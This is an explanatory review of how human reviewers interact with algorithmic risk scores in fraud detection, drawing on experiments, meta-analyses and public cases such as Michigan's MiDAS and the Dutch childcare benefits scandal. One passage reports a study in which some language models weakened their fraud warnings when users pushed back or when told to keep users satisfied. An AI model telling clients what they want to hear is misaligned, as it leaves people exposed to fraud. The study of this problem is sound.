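These null results do not contradict the simulator experiment, because Skitka compared students who had a computer aid with students who had no help. Her students might have obeyed an equally reliable human co-pilot just as often. Some apparent deference to machines may therefore be deference to advice of any kind, which matters for psychology but does not change the harm to a claimant who loses her money.

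Researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, have since tested people who make this kind of decision for a living. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals, recruited in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) presents the results to a wider audience. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen performed.

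One group decided without advice. Another had advice from a "generic" system that used gender and nationality, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. A third had advice from a "fair" system that used neither. The researchers told the professionals about this difference and warned those with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals did not follow either system closely. Even when one applicant had a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. They were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic one, which was discriminatory. Without advice, they favoured women. With the generic system, they discriminated against women and Italians. The fair system removed the gender gap but not the preference for Germans.

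Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. The experiment did not include a human adviser, so it can't show that they would have listened more to a person. It is also unclear whether they used the advice selectively. The researchers write that people followed the generic system more often when it agreed with their preferences, but in the statistical analysis those preferences affected choices equally with and without advice. The experiment shows more clearly that advice can change who gets the job or the loan even when people often reject it. So even if fraud reviewers often override a model, it could still be biasing their decisions against a particular group.

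### Screeners who caught the wrong scores

The best evidence that people can resist a faulty score comes from the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016 the county gave the hotline's screeners, who decided which calls it should investigate, a tool that scored each call from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children. The tool marked the highest-risk calls for mandatory investigation, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close one without an investigation. The county later discovered a technical fault that had given some calls the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared the screeners' decisions with the scores they should have seen.

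The screeners took the tool into account but did not follow it blindly. Before it was introduced, they sent for investigation 58% of the calls that it would have marked as mandatory to investigate, and afterwards they sent 71%. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of those whose true score was higher than the one displayed, but only about 30% of the rest. What happened later suggests that they were right, since the county provided services in more than half of the investigated cases with understated scores, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases in that range.

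Overstated scores are more relevant to fraud review, and the screeners were worse at catching them than understated ones. They investigated 66% of all calls marked mandatory and 57% of those that the fault had wrongly marked. Outside the highest band of scores, the researchers saw no clear sign that screeners noticed when a score was too high. The Pennsylvania evidence that reviewers can spot an honest person with a high score is therefore encouraging but weaker.

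The screeners also had advantages that a fraud reviewer may lack. They heard the caller's account, which was not available to the model, and they could open the county's own records, which still showed the right values for the entries that the faulty tool had read as zero. In fraud screening, the data behind a false positive are often correct. For example, a claimant may really have changed her bank details the day before, so no record contradicts the score. The reviewer then has to find an innocent explanation that may not be in any database he can open.

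De-Arteaga and colleagues think that time to inspect the records also helped, as did experience, because the screeners had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. HMRC's temporary staff lacked that experience. The screeners also had some authority. They needed permission to reject a mandatory mark, but they or their supervisors rejected a third of these marks. They had a practical reason to resist the tool as well, because an investigation makes work for the agency, whereas refusing a claim may end the work on it. The county investigated about 45% of calls both before and after the tool arrived, probably because it had no capacity for more.

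The study looked back at past decisions, so it can't show which of these advantages mattered most. It also measures errors against the score that the tool should have displayed, which is itself only a prediction. Its strength over the laboratory studies is that the screeners were trained staff dealing with real children.

The hotline's tool showed screeners a number without reasons. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that displaying the underlying data might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged screeners from opening the original records. A case summary written by a language model could likewise discourage fraud reviewers from opening the file. A reviewer who sees only a score has to open the file to learn anything about the claimant, but a fluent summary may look complete, and he may not notice that it leaves out the bank's letter. If the model that writes the summary also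 receives the score, it may select facts that fit the score, and the reviewer could mistake these for independent confirmation. This prediction comes from research on alerts and numbers, and an agency could test it by leaving a decisive document out of some summaries.

### What makes deference or resistance more likely

Earlier studies that De-Arteaga and colleagues review link over-reliance to complex tasks and time pressure. They also found that people who had to account for their decisions over-relied less. Accountability is unlikely to help where reviewers answer only for the frauds they let through.

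American judges show how strongly people can resist risk scores. In 2011 Kentucky required its judges to consult a risk assessment in every pretrial release decision. According to Green and Chen, the tool recommended immediate release without bail for 90% of defendants, but the share judges released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back towards its old level. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite research which found that judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for black defendants than for white ones.

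Fear of blame could partly explain why a judge rejects advice to be lenient while a fraud reviewer accepts a flag. A judge who releases a dangerous person may read about it in the newspaper, so rejecting the advice is safer for him, while a reviewer is safer following advice to be strict. Fear of blame can't be the only factor, because in Maryland, where clerical errors had produced wrong sentencing recommendations, judges tended to go along with those that were too low for violent offences and to discount those that were too high.

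Whether reviewers follow a score also depends on the kind of question they are answering. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover, such as whether an engine is on fire. Research on algorithm aversion mostly concerns forecasts, such as how well a student will do, where every adviser is sometimes wrong and people see the system fail. Fraud review is a form of diagnosis, since the claimant has either lied or not. This suggests that deference is the greater danger, particularly where reviewers seldom learn that they have wrongly refused a claim. Where they do learn this, and most flags prove false, they may come to distrust the model and approve fraudulent claims.

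Employers also influence this balance. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the European professionals, Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants put their company's interests before their own idea of fairness when the two conflicted. Participants also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a system, and complained that nobody told them whether their decisions had turned out well. A reviewer in that position will probably treat the score as the organisation's view and need an unusually strong case to contradict it.

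Experience may be the hardest of these conditions to preserve. The Pennsylvania screeners had learned to judge calls without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the tool's introduction would catch its errors equally well. If not, an agency's reviewers could defer to the score more as older staff retire, even if the model, rules and time per case stay the same.

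## Do a person and a score together detect fraud better than either alone?

Whether an organisation should rely on a model, a reviewer or both depends on how many frauds each arrangement stops and how many honest people it refuses. Automation bias alone isn't enough to decide the question.

A fair test needs four conditions: the model alone, the reviewer alone, the reviewer with the score, and the reviewer with the score and an explanation of it. Researchers need the model-only results to tell whether reviewers improve on the model, and the reviewer-only results to tell whether the score helps reviewers. Comparing the last two conditions separates the effect of the explanation from that of the score.

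The cases in each condition also have to be comparable, with about as much fraud as reviewers see at work, and each kind of error has to be weighted by the harm it does. In the example of 100,000 claims, a system that paid every claim would be right 99% of the time but stop no fraud.

### Three analysts and a payment model

Two teams have run most of this test with professional fraud analysts. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) describes the first team's study. Most of the team worked at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. They used an online retailer's system that left uncertain payments, those between its two thresholds, to analysts. Three analysts judged 1,300 past payments from this middle band, and the researchers already knew which were fraudulent.

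For the first 200 payments, the analysts saw only the transaction data, such as the shipping address and billing email. For the next 200, they also saw the score. For the other 900, they saw the data, the score and an explanation, which listed the six pieces of data that affected the score most, in red if they raised it and green if they lowered it. LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, three common methods of estimating these effects, each generated 300 of the explanations.

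The analysts were right 62% of the time with the data alone and 51% with the score. The researchers had chosen the payments so that half were fraudulent, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. The drop in accuracy was significant by the researchers' 10% standard (p = 0.08), though not by the more usual 5%. Explanations raised accuracy to between 57% and 60%, but this gain over the score alone could easily be chance. The analysts were faster with the score, taking 45 seconds per payment instead of 60.

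Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, with the same retailer and the same three analysts, who judged 500 payments in each of seven conditions. This time, 15% of the payments were fraudulent, as in the retailer's real review queue, and the analysts could escalate a payment to a senior colleague, as they could at work. Two new conditions had fake explanations. One listed randomly chosen data, and the other listed irrelevant details such as the last two digits of the card number.

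| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Frauds caught, 2021 | Honest refused, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Frauds caught, 2022 | Honest refused, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62% | 36% | 16% | 77% | 49% | 19% | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51% | 25% | 20% | 82% | 49% | 12% | 8.9% |
| With LIME | 59% | 27% | 10% | 83% | 39% | 8% | 11.6% |
| With SHAP | 60% | 31% | 12% | 82% | 38% | 11% | 9.7% |
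| With TreeInterpreter | 57% | 26% | 13% | 81% | 41% | 12% | 10.0% |
| With random explanation | – | – | – | 83% | 39% | 10% | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant explanation | – | – | – | 81% | 30% | 10% | 9.7% |

In the second experiment, the score raised accuracy from 77% to 82%, and the analysts refused fewer honest customers without missing more fraud. Adding the genuine explanations had no further detectable effect, except that two of the three made the analysts slower. The analysts did about as well with the fake explanations as with the real ones.

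Explanations did make the analysts more confident. They said they were sure of 12% of their decisions with the data alone, 24% with the score, and between 27% and 36% with a genuine explanation. If an organisation asked its reviewers whether explanations helped, they would probably say yes.

The average time per payment fell from 79 seconds to 51 when the analysts saw the score, counting ten minutes for each payment they escalated. Escalations fell from 5.9% to 2.2% of payments, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved. The score therefore saved time mainly because the analysts sent fewer cases to a senior analyst, who could find new evidence by contacting the customer. This doesn't seem to have hurt the retailer, but in the kind of case that was no longer escalated, a customer might have shown that the payment was legitimate.

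### Why the two experiments disagree

One reason is that half the payments in the first experiment were fraudulent, while the analysts were used to a queue with 15% fraud. They approved roughly three quarters of the payments, which is reasonable when 15% are fraudulent but guarantees many mistakes when 50% are. If they had caught the same proportion of frauds and refused the same proportion of honest payments at a 15% fraud rate, their accuracy would have been about 77% with the data alone and 78% to 80% with explanations. The finding that analysts do best without any help from the model therefore depended on an artificial fraud rate.

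The same calculation gives about 72% for the score without an explanation, which is still the worst result, so the fraud rate can't directly explain why the score reduced accuracy in one experiment and increased it in the other. The difference may have been luck, since the first two conditions of the 2021 experiment each contained only about a hundred frauds, and the analysts caught about eleven fewer with the score than without it.

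The second team also changed what counted as success. It asked how much revenue the retailer lost through the analysts' mistakes:

share of revenue lost = (0.8 × value of honest payments refused + 3 × value of frauds approved) ÷ (4 × value of all honest payments)

The 4 is the payment plus future purchases, which the researchers assumed would be worth three times as much. A refused customer has a 50% chance of paying another way and a 10% chance of never returning, so the expected loss is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3, or 0.8 times the payment. An approved fraud costs three times its value, because the retailer loses the goods, pays a surcharge and may attract more fraud. By this measure the score made no significant difference, because it had mostly prevented refusals of legitimate customers, which cost less than approved frauds. LIME had the highest accuracy and the largest loss of revenue, although the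 differences in revenue between conditions could all be due to chance. Amarasinghe and colleagues tried many other values for these costs and found no significant difference with any of them.

However, the formula includes only the retailer's costs. The analysts refused over a third fewer honest customers when they had the score, which matters more to those customers than to the retailer. If an agency considered a wrong refusal as bad as a missed fraud, accuracy would be the right measure, and the score would have cut the analysts' errors by about a quarter.

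The second experiment is weaker evidence against explanations than it appears. Each condition contained about 75 frauds, so the apparent drop in the share caught, from 49% to about 39%, amounts to seven or eight payments. The experiment could also have missed a modest benefit. The analysts worked through the conditions in a fixed order, with the data first and the explanations last, so practice may account for some of the differences. They got no feedback during the experiment, and one said in an interview afterwards that it would help to know how accurate each explanation had been on earlier payments.

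Neither team tested the model alone. Without analysts, the retailer's simplest option would be to approve the whole middle band. That would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition, but it would let through every fraud in the band. If frauds and honest payments were worth the same on average, this policy would lose about 13% of revenue by the formula above, compared with 9% to 12% for the analysts. The analysts therefore probably did better than blanket approval, before counting their wages. But the model might have done better than the analysts if it refused the riskiest payments in the band and approved the rest, and neither experiment can rule that out.

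### What experiments in other fields found

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis published in Nature Human Behaviour, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, all of which measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare tasks with different scales, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results.

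A person and a model together performed considerably better than the person alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). An organisation can therefore truthfully report that its model improves its reviewers' decisions, even if the model would make better decisions without them.

The combination did worst on decisions, in which people choose from fixed options as a fraud reviewer does (g = −0.27). It came out slightly ahead on creative tasks such as writing (g = 0.19), though that gain could be chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work divides naturally, since the AI can fill in routine parts while the person supplies the ideas. In most of the decision experiments, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice.

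The combination also beat both the person and the AI when the person was the better of the two (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments in the analysis, the AI was right 73% of the time in each task. People who sorted real hotel reviews from fake ones were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, so they would have done better by always following the AI. People who identified birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

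For fraud review, this means the benefit of a reviewer depends on what he can find out. He may be more accurate than the model if he has time to look beyond its data, but probably not otherwise. The average result can't settle this for any particular agency, because the experiments varied enormously and few resembled an investigation. Vaccaro and colleagues also point out that people who are less accurate than the AI may still be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious errors, and a false accusation of fraud could be one of these.

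The same researchers have since built a self-updating version, in which AI programs find the studies and extract the numbers. In October 2026, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reported on 1,955 results from 420 papers. People and AI together again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 results included the AI alone. The update covers generative AI, which produces text or images, and excludes simple predictive models. It therefore provides little direct evidence about risk scores, but it suggests that the problem hasn't gone away as AI has improved.

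The two analyses differ on whether explanations help. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the newer studies people gained more from AI that gave them. This may be because a language model can give more useful reasons than a list of six data points. But studies with explanations may also differ from the rest in other ways, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the AI's work. For a reviewer looking at a conventional fraud score, the experiment by Amarasinghe and colleagues is more relevant.

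### Sending each case to whoever decides it best

If one partner is better at some cases and the other at others, it may be better to divide the cases than to have both consider every one. Learning to defer is a method for doing this. A rule, fitted to past decisions, sends each case either to the model or to a particular reviewer. For each possible decision-maker, the rule estimates:

expected cost = chance of fraud × chance of missing it × cost of a missed fraud + chance of honesty × chance of a wrong refusal × cost of a wrong refusal

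It then looks for the assignment with the lowest total cost that gives no reviewer more cases than they can handle. The retailer's three bands are a crude version of this because they depend only on the score and treat all analysts alike.

Suppose an agency has 300 flags in three groups of 100. A missed fraud costs £300 and a wrong refusal costs £200. Two reviewers can handle 100 flags each, and the model can handle any number. The table shows the errors that each reviewer and the model would make, and the total cost of those errors.

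| Group of 100 flags | Model | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high score (90 frauds) | 0 missed, 10 wrongly refused: £2,000 | 9 missed, 1 wrongly refused: £2,900 | 9 missed, 2 wrongly refused: £3,100 |
| New bank details (30 frauds) | 30 missed, 0 wrongly refused: £9,000 | 3 missed, 7 wrongly refused: £2,300 | 9 missed, 14 wrongly refused: £5,500 |
| Odd documents (20 frauds) | 20 missed, 0 wrongly refused: £6,000 | 4 missed, 8 wrongly refused: £2,800 | 5 missed, 8 wrongly refused: £3,100 |

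On its own, the model refuses everyone in the first group and pays everyone in the other two, at a total cost of £17,000. The best assignment costs £7,400. It leaves the very high scores to the model and gives the new bank details to reviewer A and the documents to reviewer B. Reviewer A is better than B at everything, but the difference is small for documents and large for bank details, so A's time is worth more there.

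The problem with this assignment is that the model refuses 100 people by itself, ten of whom are honest. An advisory-only design would forbid those refusals. If only a person may refuse a claim, the cheapest option is for reviewer B to take the very high scores and the model to pay all the claims with odd documents, which costs £11,400 in total. Wrong refusals fall from 25 to 9, but missed frauds rise from 8 to 32. Hiring a third reviewer as good as B would reduce the cost to £8,500, before wages.

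The result also depends on the cost assigned to a wrong refusal. If the agency included the harm to the claimant and set that cost at £600, the cheapest assignment would be the one in which only people refuse claims, even if no rule required it. An agency that says it is more efficient to let the model refuse claims has therefore already put a cost on refusing an honest person, perhaps without noticing.

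In practice, the hard part is filling in the table with each reviewer's error rates for each kind of case. The agency can't get these from its own records if it counts every refusal as a confirmed fraud. Reviewers also change as they learn or tire, and may decide differently once they know that the system sends them only the difficult cases. FiFAR, a public dataset of fraud cases, avoids the problem by using simulated reviewers, so researchers can compare how well assignment rules work, including when reviewers' time is short. But FiFAR's designers chose the simulated reviewers' strengths and weaknesses. A rule that saves money on FiFAR might save nothing with real reviewers, who may all find the same cases difficult.

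There is little evidence from real people on dividing the work in advance. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis tested it. Their average result was positive (g = 0.22), but the margin of error ran from −0.42 to 0.87. In the 2026 update, combinations that divided the work did better than those that did not. Most of this evidence comes from splitting a task into parts, such as having one partner gather information and the other judge it, so it may not apply to assigning whole cases to one partner or the other.

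### When the client wants to be deceived

The usual argument for human review assumes that the person protects against risks from the model. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026), a preprint from April, tested a situation that could reverse these roles, in which an investor asks for advice about a fraudulent scheme he already wants to join. Powdthavee expected language models to tell such investors what they wanted to hear, because developers train the models partly on people's approval of their answers.

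He had seven models, including versions of Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini, advise clients on twelve investments in 3,360 conversations. Three investments were ordinary, three were risky but legitimate, and six were fraudulent. Some of the frauds promised impossible returns, such as 40% a year without any ups and downs, while others promised returns that were only implausible. The client began by either asking for an honest assessment or sounding enthusiastic, then argued with any warning in up to two more messages. For comparison, 1,201 American adults recruited online each played the adviser for one of the same investments.

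The models never recommended a fraudulent investment in their first answer, but 13% to 14% of the people did. The client's opening enthusiasm made no significant difference to the people's answers, so they had simply failed to recognise the fraud. When the client argued back, between 16% and 26% of the people who had given a warning dropped it, depending on the type of fraud and the opening message, compared with at most 8% for the models. However, GPT-4o mini's warnings became much weaker under pressure, while those of Claude and Gemini became slightly stronger.

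The people did better in one respect. They recommended ordinary investments, such as a fund that tracks the American stock market, 78% of the time, compared with 44% for the models. The models gave hardly any warnings about these investments, so failing to recommend one seldom meant flagging it as fraud. Still, a payment system that failed to approve honest transactions this often would hold up many of them as false positives.

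The experiment doesn't show that models are better than professionals, because the participants were neither financial advisers nor fraud analysts. The frauds were also clearer than most real ones. People and models were assessed differently, since a language model graded the models' answers, while the main figures for people came from their own reports of whether they were still giving a warning. When the same model graded what people had written to the enthusiastic clients, only 4% to 12% had dropped their warnings, though this excluded the more than a quarter of participants whose replies were unusable. Powdthavee also tested the models without the instructions that a company would normally add. In a further test, an instruction to keep users satisfied weakened the models' warnings but didn't stop them.

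These results are most relevant when the customer is the victim. A bank employee who phones a customer about a suspicious transfer may find that she insists on sending the money because the fraudster has persuaded her it is safe. The employee is under the kind of pressure that Powdthavee simulated, and a model that kept repeating its warning could protect the customer if the employee gave in. But Powdthavee tested people and models separately, so it remains unknown whether an adviser who could see the model's warning would follow it or give in to the client.

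## What happened when public agencies kept a person in the process?

In the experiments with fraud analysts, the researchers already knew which payments were fraudulent. Public agencies seldom know this about their own cases, but Michigan's unemployment agency reviewed tens of thousands of its fraud findings, which allows a comparison between those a computer made alone and those that involved an investigator.

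### Michigan's computer and its investigators

From October 2013 to August 2015, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS to look for fraudulent benefit claims. MiDAS could find a claimant guilty of fraud and impose a penalty without staff involvement. In other cases, it started the file and an investigator took over. According to Carr's summary of a lawsuit over the system, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, some of the people MiDAS wrongly accused lost wages, tax refunds or their homes. The state later settled the lawsuit for $20 million.

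The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped issuing fraud findings by computer in August 2015. It then reviewed its earlier findings, partly because Michigan congressman Sander Levin kept pressing it to. The final results are in the agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Number reversed |
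|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% | about 44,100 |

The error rate was roughly half as high in the cases investigators handled, but the table can't show that the investigators caused the difference, because the agency did not assign cases to the two rows at random. If the cases left to the computer tended to be those in which a claimant had not answered a letter, for example, they had the least evidence, and more of the findings would have been wrong even if investigators had made them.

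The second row contains only people who received a fraud penalty, so it also leaves out every case in which an investigator correctly cleared the claimant. The published figures therefore can't show how many of the computer's mistakes investigators caught. Suppose that 85 of every 100 cases referred to investigators were wrong, the same share as among the computer's own findings. If the investigators upheld all 15 correct cases and 44% of their findings were still wrong, they must have accused about 12 innocent people and cleared the other 73, catching 86% of the computer's mistakes. But if only 44 of every 100 referred cases were wrong, investigators who signed every one unread would have produced the same 44%.

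Appeals matter less, because they could not close the gap between the two reversal rates. The review excluded 4,955 cases that claimants had already appealed, and people with strong evidence may have been more likely to appeal. Still, even if all of these were investigators' cases and every claimant had won, the investigators' reversal rate would rise only to 54%. If they were all computer findings that the judges upheld, the computer's rate would fall to 76%.

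### What Michigan's reversals mean

A reversal did not necessarily mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money. Fraud requires intent, and the agency says that in most of the reversed cases people had been overpaid but had not meant to deceive anyone. The agency had a reason to prefer this explanation, since it makes the errors sound smaller, but a false accusation of fraud is serious even if the person owes some money back. A computer that compares wages with benefit payments may correctly detect an overpayment without any evidence of intent, while an investigator can at least ask the claimant what happened.

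An earlier progress report, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gives more detail on the cases that staff had worked on. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of these cases and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%. In 72% of the reversals, the error arose because the agency had taken the wages an employer reported for a whole quarter and spread them evenly across the weeks.

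Suppose a cook earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other eight. Averaging her wages over the quarter gives $500 a week, which makes it look as if she worked during those eight weeks and lied when she reported no earnings. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice.

These cases had a person in the process. The investigator could have asked the cook's employer which weeks she had worked, but if he accepted the average, he signed off without adding any evidence. Staff can catch a computer's errors only where they don't share the assumptions built into it, and in Michigan the faulty assumption came from the agency's own practice.

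Another 15% of the reversals came from information the agency obtained when it managed to contact the claimant. In 7.5%, nobody had taken into account information that the agency received after its decision. Only 5% of the reversals involved no overpayment. Some of the people whose findings the agency reversed may have been guilty, because it reversed any finding based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which the agency often had trouble getting.

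It is also unclear how much the staff had done. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said in January 2017 that the cases still to be reviewed had involved both staff and contact with the claimant (*UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer*, 2017). By May it described about 28,000 cases as having "some level of staff involvement", but in August it counted only 22,589 that had gone to an investigator. In some cases, therefore, staff may have done much less than investigate.

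### Where the 93% comes from

Many accounts give MiDAS an error rate of 93%, a figure that comes from the first batch of cases the agency reviewed, in 2016. FOX 17 (2016) reported that the agency had overturned 93% of 22,427 cases, and Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) puts the number overturned at 20,965. Associated Press (2017) specified that the computer had made the original determinations. The headline of Michigan Public's *State review* was too broad because it applied the 93% to the state's fraud findings in general.

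The first batch is probably part of the 40,195 computer-only findings in the final count, although the agency's figures don't confirm it. If so, the agency reversed about 74% of the remaining 17,768 and 85% of the two groups combined, which makes 85% the best single reversal rate to use for the computer alone. The rate for all the findings that nobody appealed is 70%, as WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) correctly reported.

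Since August 2015, trained staff have made every fraud determination, and they contact the claimant or employer if they need more information. The nearest figure to an error rate is the 41% of appealed agency decisions that judges reversed or changed in the year to September 2016, a period almost entirely after the change. But that figure covers appeals of every kind, and people who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case.

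### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch officials who checked childcare benefits worked under a harsher law than Michigan's investigators did, and knew less about why a case had reached them. Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023) reports that thousands of families, most of them of migrant background, were wrongly accused of cheating. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

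The Dutch Tax Administration pays childcare benefit to working parents in advance and settles the exact amount later. It scored applications with a risk model trained on earlier ones, and officials examined the highest-scoring applications by hand. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority reported that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Authority judged this unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the Tax Administration €2.75 million.

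The officials received no information about why an application had scored high, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). They knew that a family was under suspicion but not that nationality might be part of the reason, so they couldn't discount the score on that basis. They would naturally assume that something in the file was wrong and keep looking until they found it.

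He would often have found a gap, because parents had to document their hours, their costs and their own contribution. *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary committee of inquiry, describes what could follow from even a small one. A parent who could not show that she had paid her whole share might have to repay the entire year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros. The Tax Administration read the law this way, and the highest administrative court upheld that reading until October 2019. The demand did not depend on a risk score, so a parent whom an official had picked at random would have faced the same one.

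Officials also did a good deal of harm without the model. When they suspected a childminding agency of fraud, they sometimes stopped benefits for all the parents who used it, before examining any family's case. A government advisory committee chaired by former minister Piet Hein Donner reviewed one such investigation, which affected about 300 families, and concluded in 2019 that the Tax Administration had shown institutional bias. The Tax Administration also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which shut them out of ordinary repayment plans.

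The number of victims is therefore a poor measure of the model's errors. A model without the nationality indicator would have spread the checks more fairly, but the families it selected would have faced the same officials and the same repayment rule. A milder rule would have spared families however officials had found them. The case can't show what officials would have done if they had known the reasons for a score, but even a careful and sympathetic reviewer had to apply a rule that did not allow a proportionate result.

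### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Dutch cities kept using algorithms to look for welfare fraud after the scandal, and Global Voices reports that nearly all of them withheld the details from journalists and researchers. Amsterdam was more open, and MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained several versions of the city's model, Smart Check, and data on how it had scored real applicants. They published their findings in 2025.

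Smart Check scored welfare applications before the city paid any benefits. *Researchworthiness*, the official entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, describes it as a tool that helped staff decide whether an application deserved investigation. The tool was advisory only, and the city took the risk of discrimination seriously from the beginning. When tests on past cases showed that the model was biased, the city revised it, then tested it on live applications in 2023.

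Some biases remained in the pilot after the revision, including one against women, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of the reporting project. MIT Technology Review reports that the model was also no better than the city's caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate. City officials had hoped the system would be both fair and effective. They found that it was neither and abandoned it.

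The correction may have failed because the past data came from people whom officials had already chosen to investigate. A model that treats two groups equally within that selection can still treat them unequally among all applicants. Chance may also have contributed, because a short pilot yields few completed investigations for each group.

Comparing the model with caseworkers helps show whether the agency needs the model at all, which a comparison with random selection would not. However, the pilot tested who should choose the applications for investigation, so it provides little evidence on whether investigators would have cleared the applicants wrongly flagged. It also does not prove that the caseworkers were fair. It shows only that the model did not improve on them enough to justify its own bias.

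People did change the outcome in Amsterdam, but through a decision by the city rather than by an individual reviewer. The city stopped Smart Check because it had measured the model's errors and had a benchmark to compare them with.

### Tax inspectors who left the file closed

A person can also overrule a model by not acting on its advice. In Senegal, where tax inspectors had always chosen which firms to audit, economists arranged with the tax authority to use a risk score to select about half of the cases. Nobody forced the inspectors to carry out the audits selected this way.

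*How to Target Enforcement at Scale* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022) describes the score, which used a fixed formula with two kinds of indicator. Some compared a firm's tax return with outside records, so a firm scored higher if it declared less revenue than its customs records implied. The others compared the firm with similar firms and raised the score if, say, its profit margin was unusually low. The researchers gave more weight to the first kind, since a low margin may just mean a bad year, and added up the results over four years. They preferred this formula to machine learning because inspectors could understand it and few past audits existed in digital form. An early machine-learning version had predicted past evasion about equally well.

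The inspectors made their own selections first, without knowing which firms would be selected by score. The researchers then ranked the firms in each tax office by score and took roughly the same number from the top. A committee at the tax authority removed a few firms, mostly because they had recently been audited. The trial's registration, *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr, 2018), lists 317 full audits, in which a team visits the firm, and 798 short ones, which a single inspector does from the office. Of the short audits, 202 were chosen at random.

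Inspectors could see which cases were not their own, because the spreadsheet marked those cases "New methods". The director general urged inspectors to work through the list in a set order that mixed both kinds, but he could not make them. Their pay and career prospects did not depend on which cases they took up.

*Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out audits selected by the score than audits they had chosen themselves. The score-selected audits also uncovered 47% less evasion, cost more relative to what they found, and did not reduce corruption. An earlier abstract by Bachas and colleagues gave 18 points and 89%, and those figures are still in circulation. *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026) records that World Bank staff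 have since rerun the code behind the newer figures and obtained the same results. This rules out some kinds of mistake, but the interpretation of the results could still be wrong.

### Were the inspectors right?

Bachas and colleagues largely accept the obvious explanation, that the inspectors knew which firms were worth auditing and ignored the rest. They attribute the results to the inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the task and the limits of the data, and calculate that even a machine-learning model would have increased detected evasion only moderately.

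But the inspectors' preference for large firms explains some of the difference. In the preliminary 2022 data, the firms they selected declared 53% more revenue on average than those selected by the score, partly because low declared revenue raised a firm's score. If two firms both hide a tenth of their sales, the larger one owes more, so a smaller sum does not necessarily mean that the firms selected by the score were more honest. Size does not explain all of the difference, because even among firms of similar size, inspectors in the same data were less likely to start the cases selected by the score.

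The inspectors who disliked the new cases also measured how much evasion those cases contained, and an inspector who expects to find nothing may not look very hard. The researchers could not rule this out by comparing the cases the score selected with those the inspectors chose. A comparison with the random audits is fairer, because both groups carried the same "New methods" label and inspectors could not tell them apart.

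The trial also tested whether giving inspectors reasons would help. For some of the short audits, inspectors received the three main risks that the formula had found. For others, they also received the firm's data, organized in a spreadsheet. In the preliminary results, neither led them to uncover significantly more evasion. This fits the experiments with the online retailer's analysts, who did no better with genuine explanations than with fake ones.

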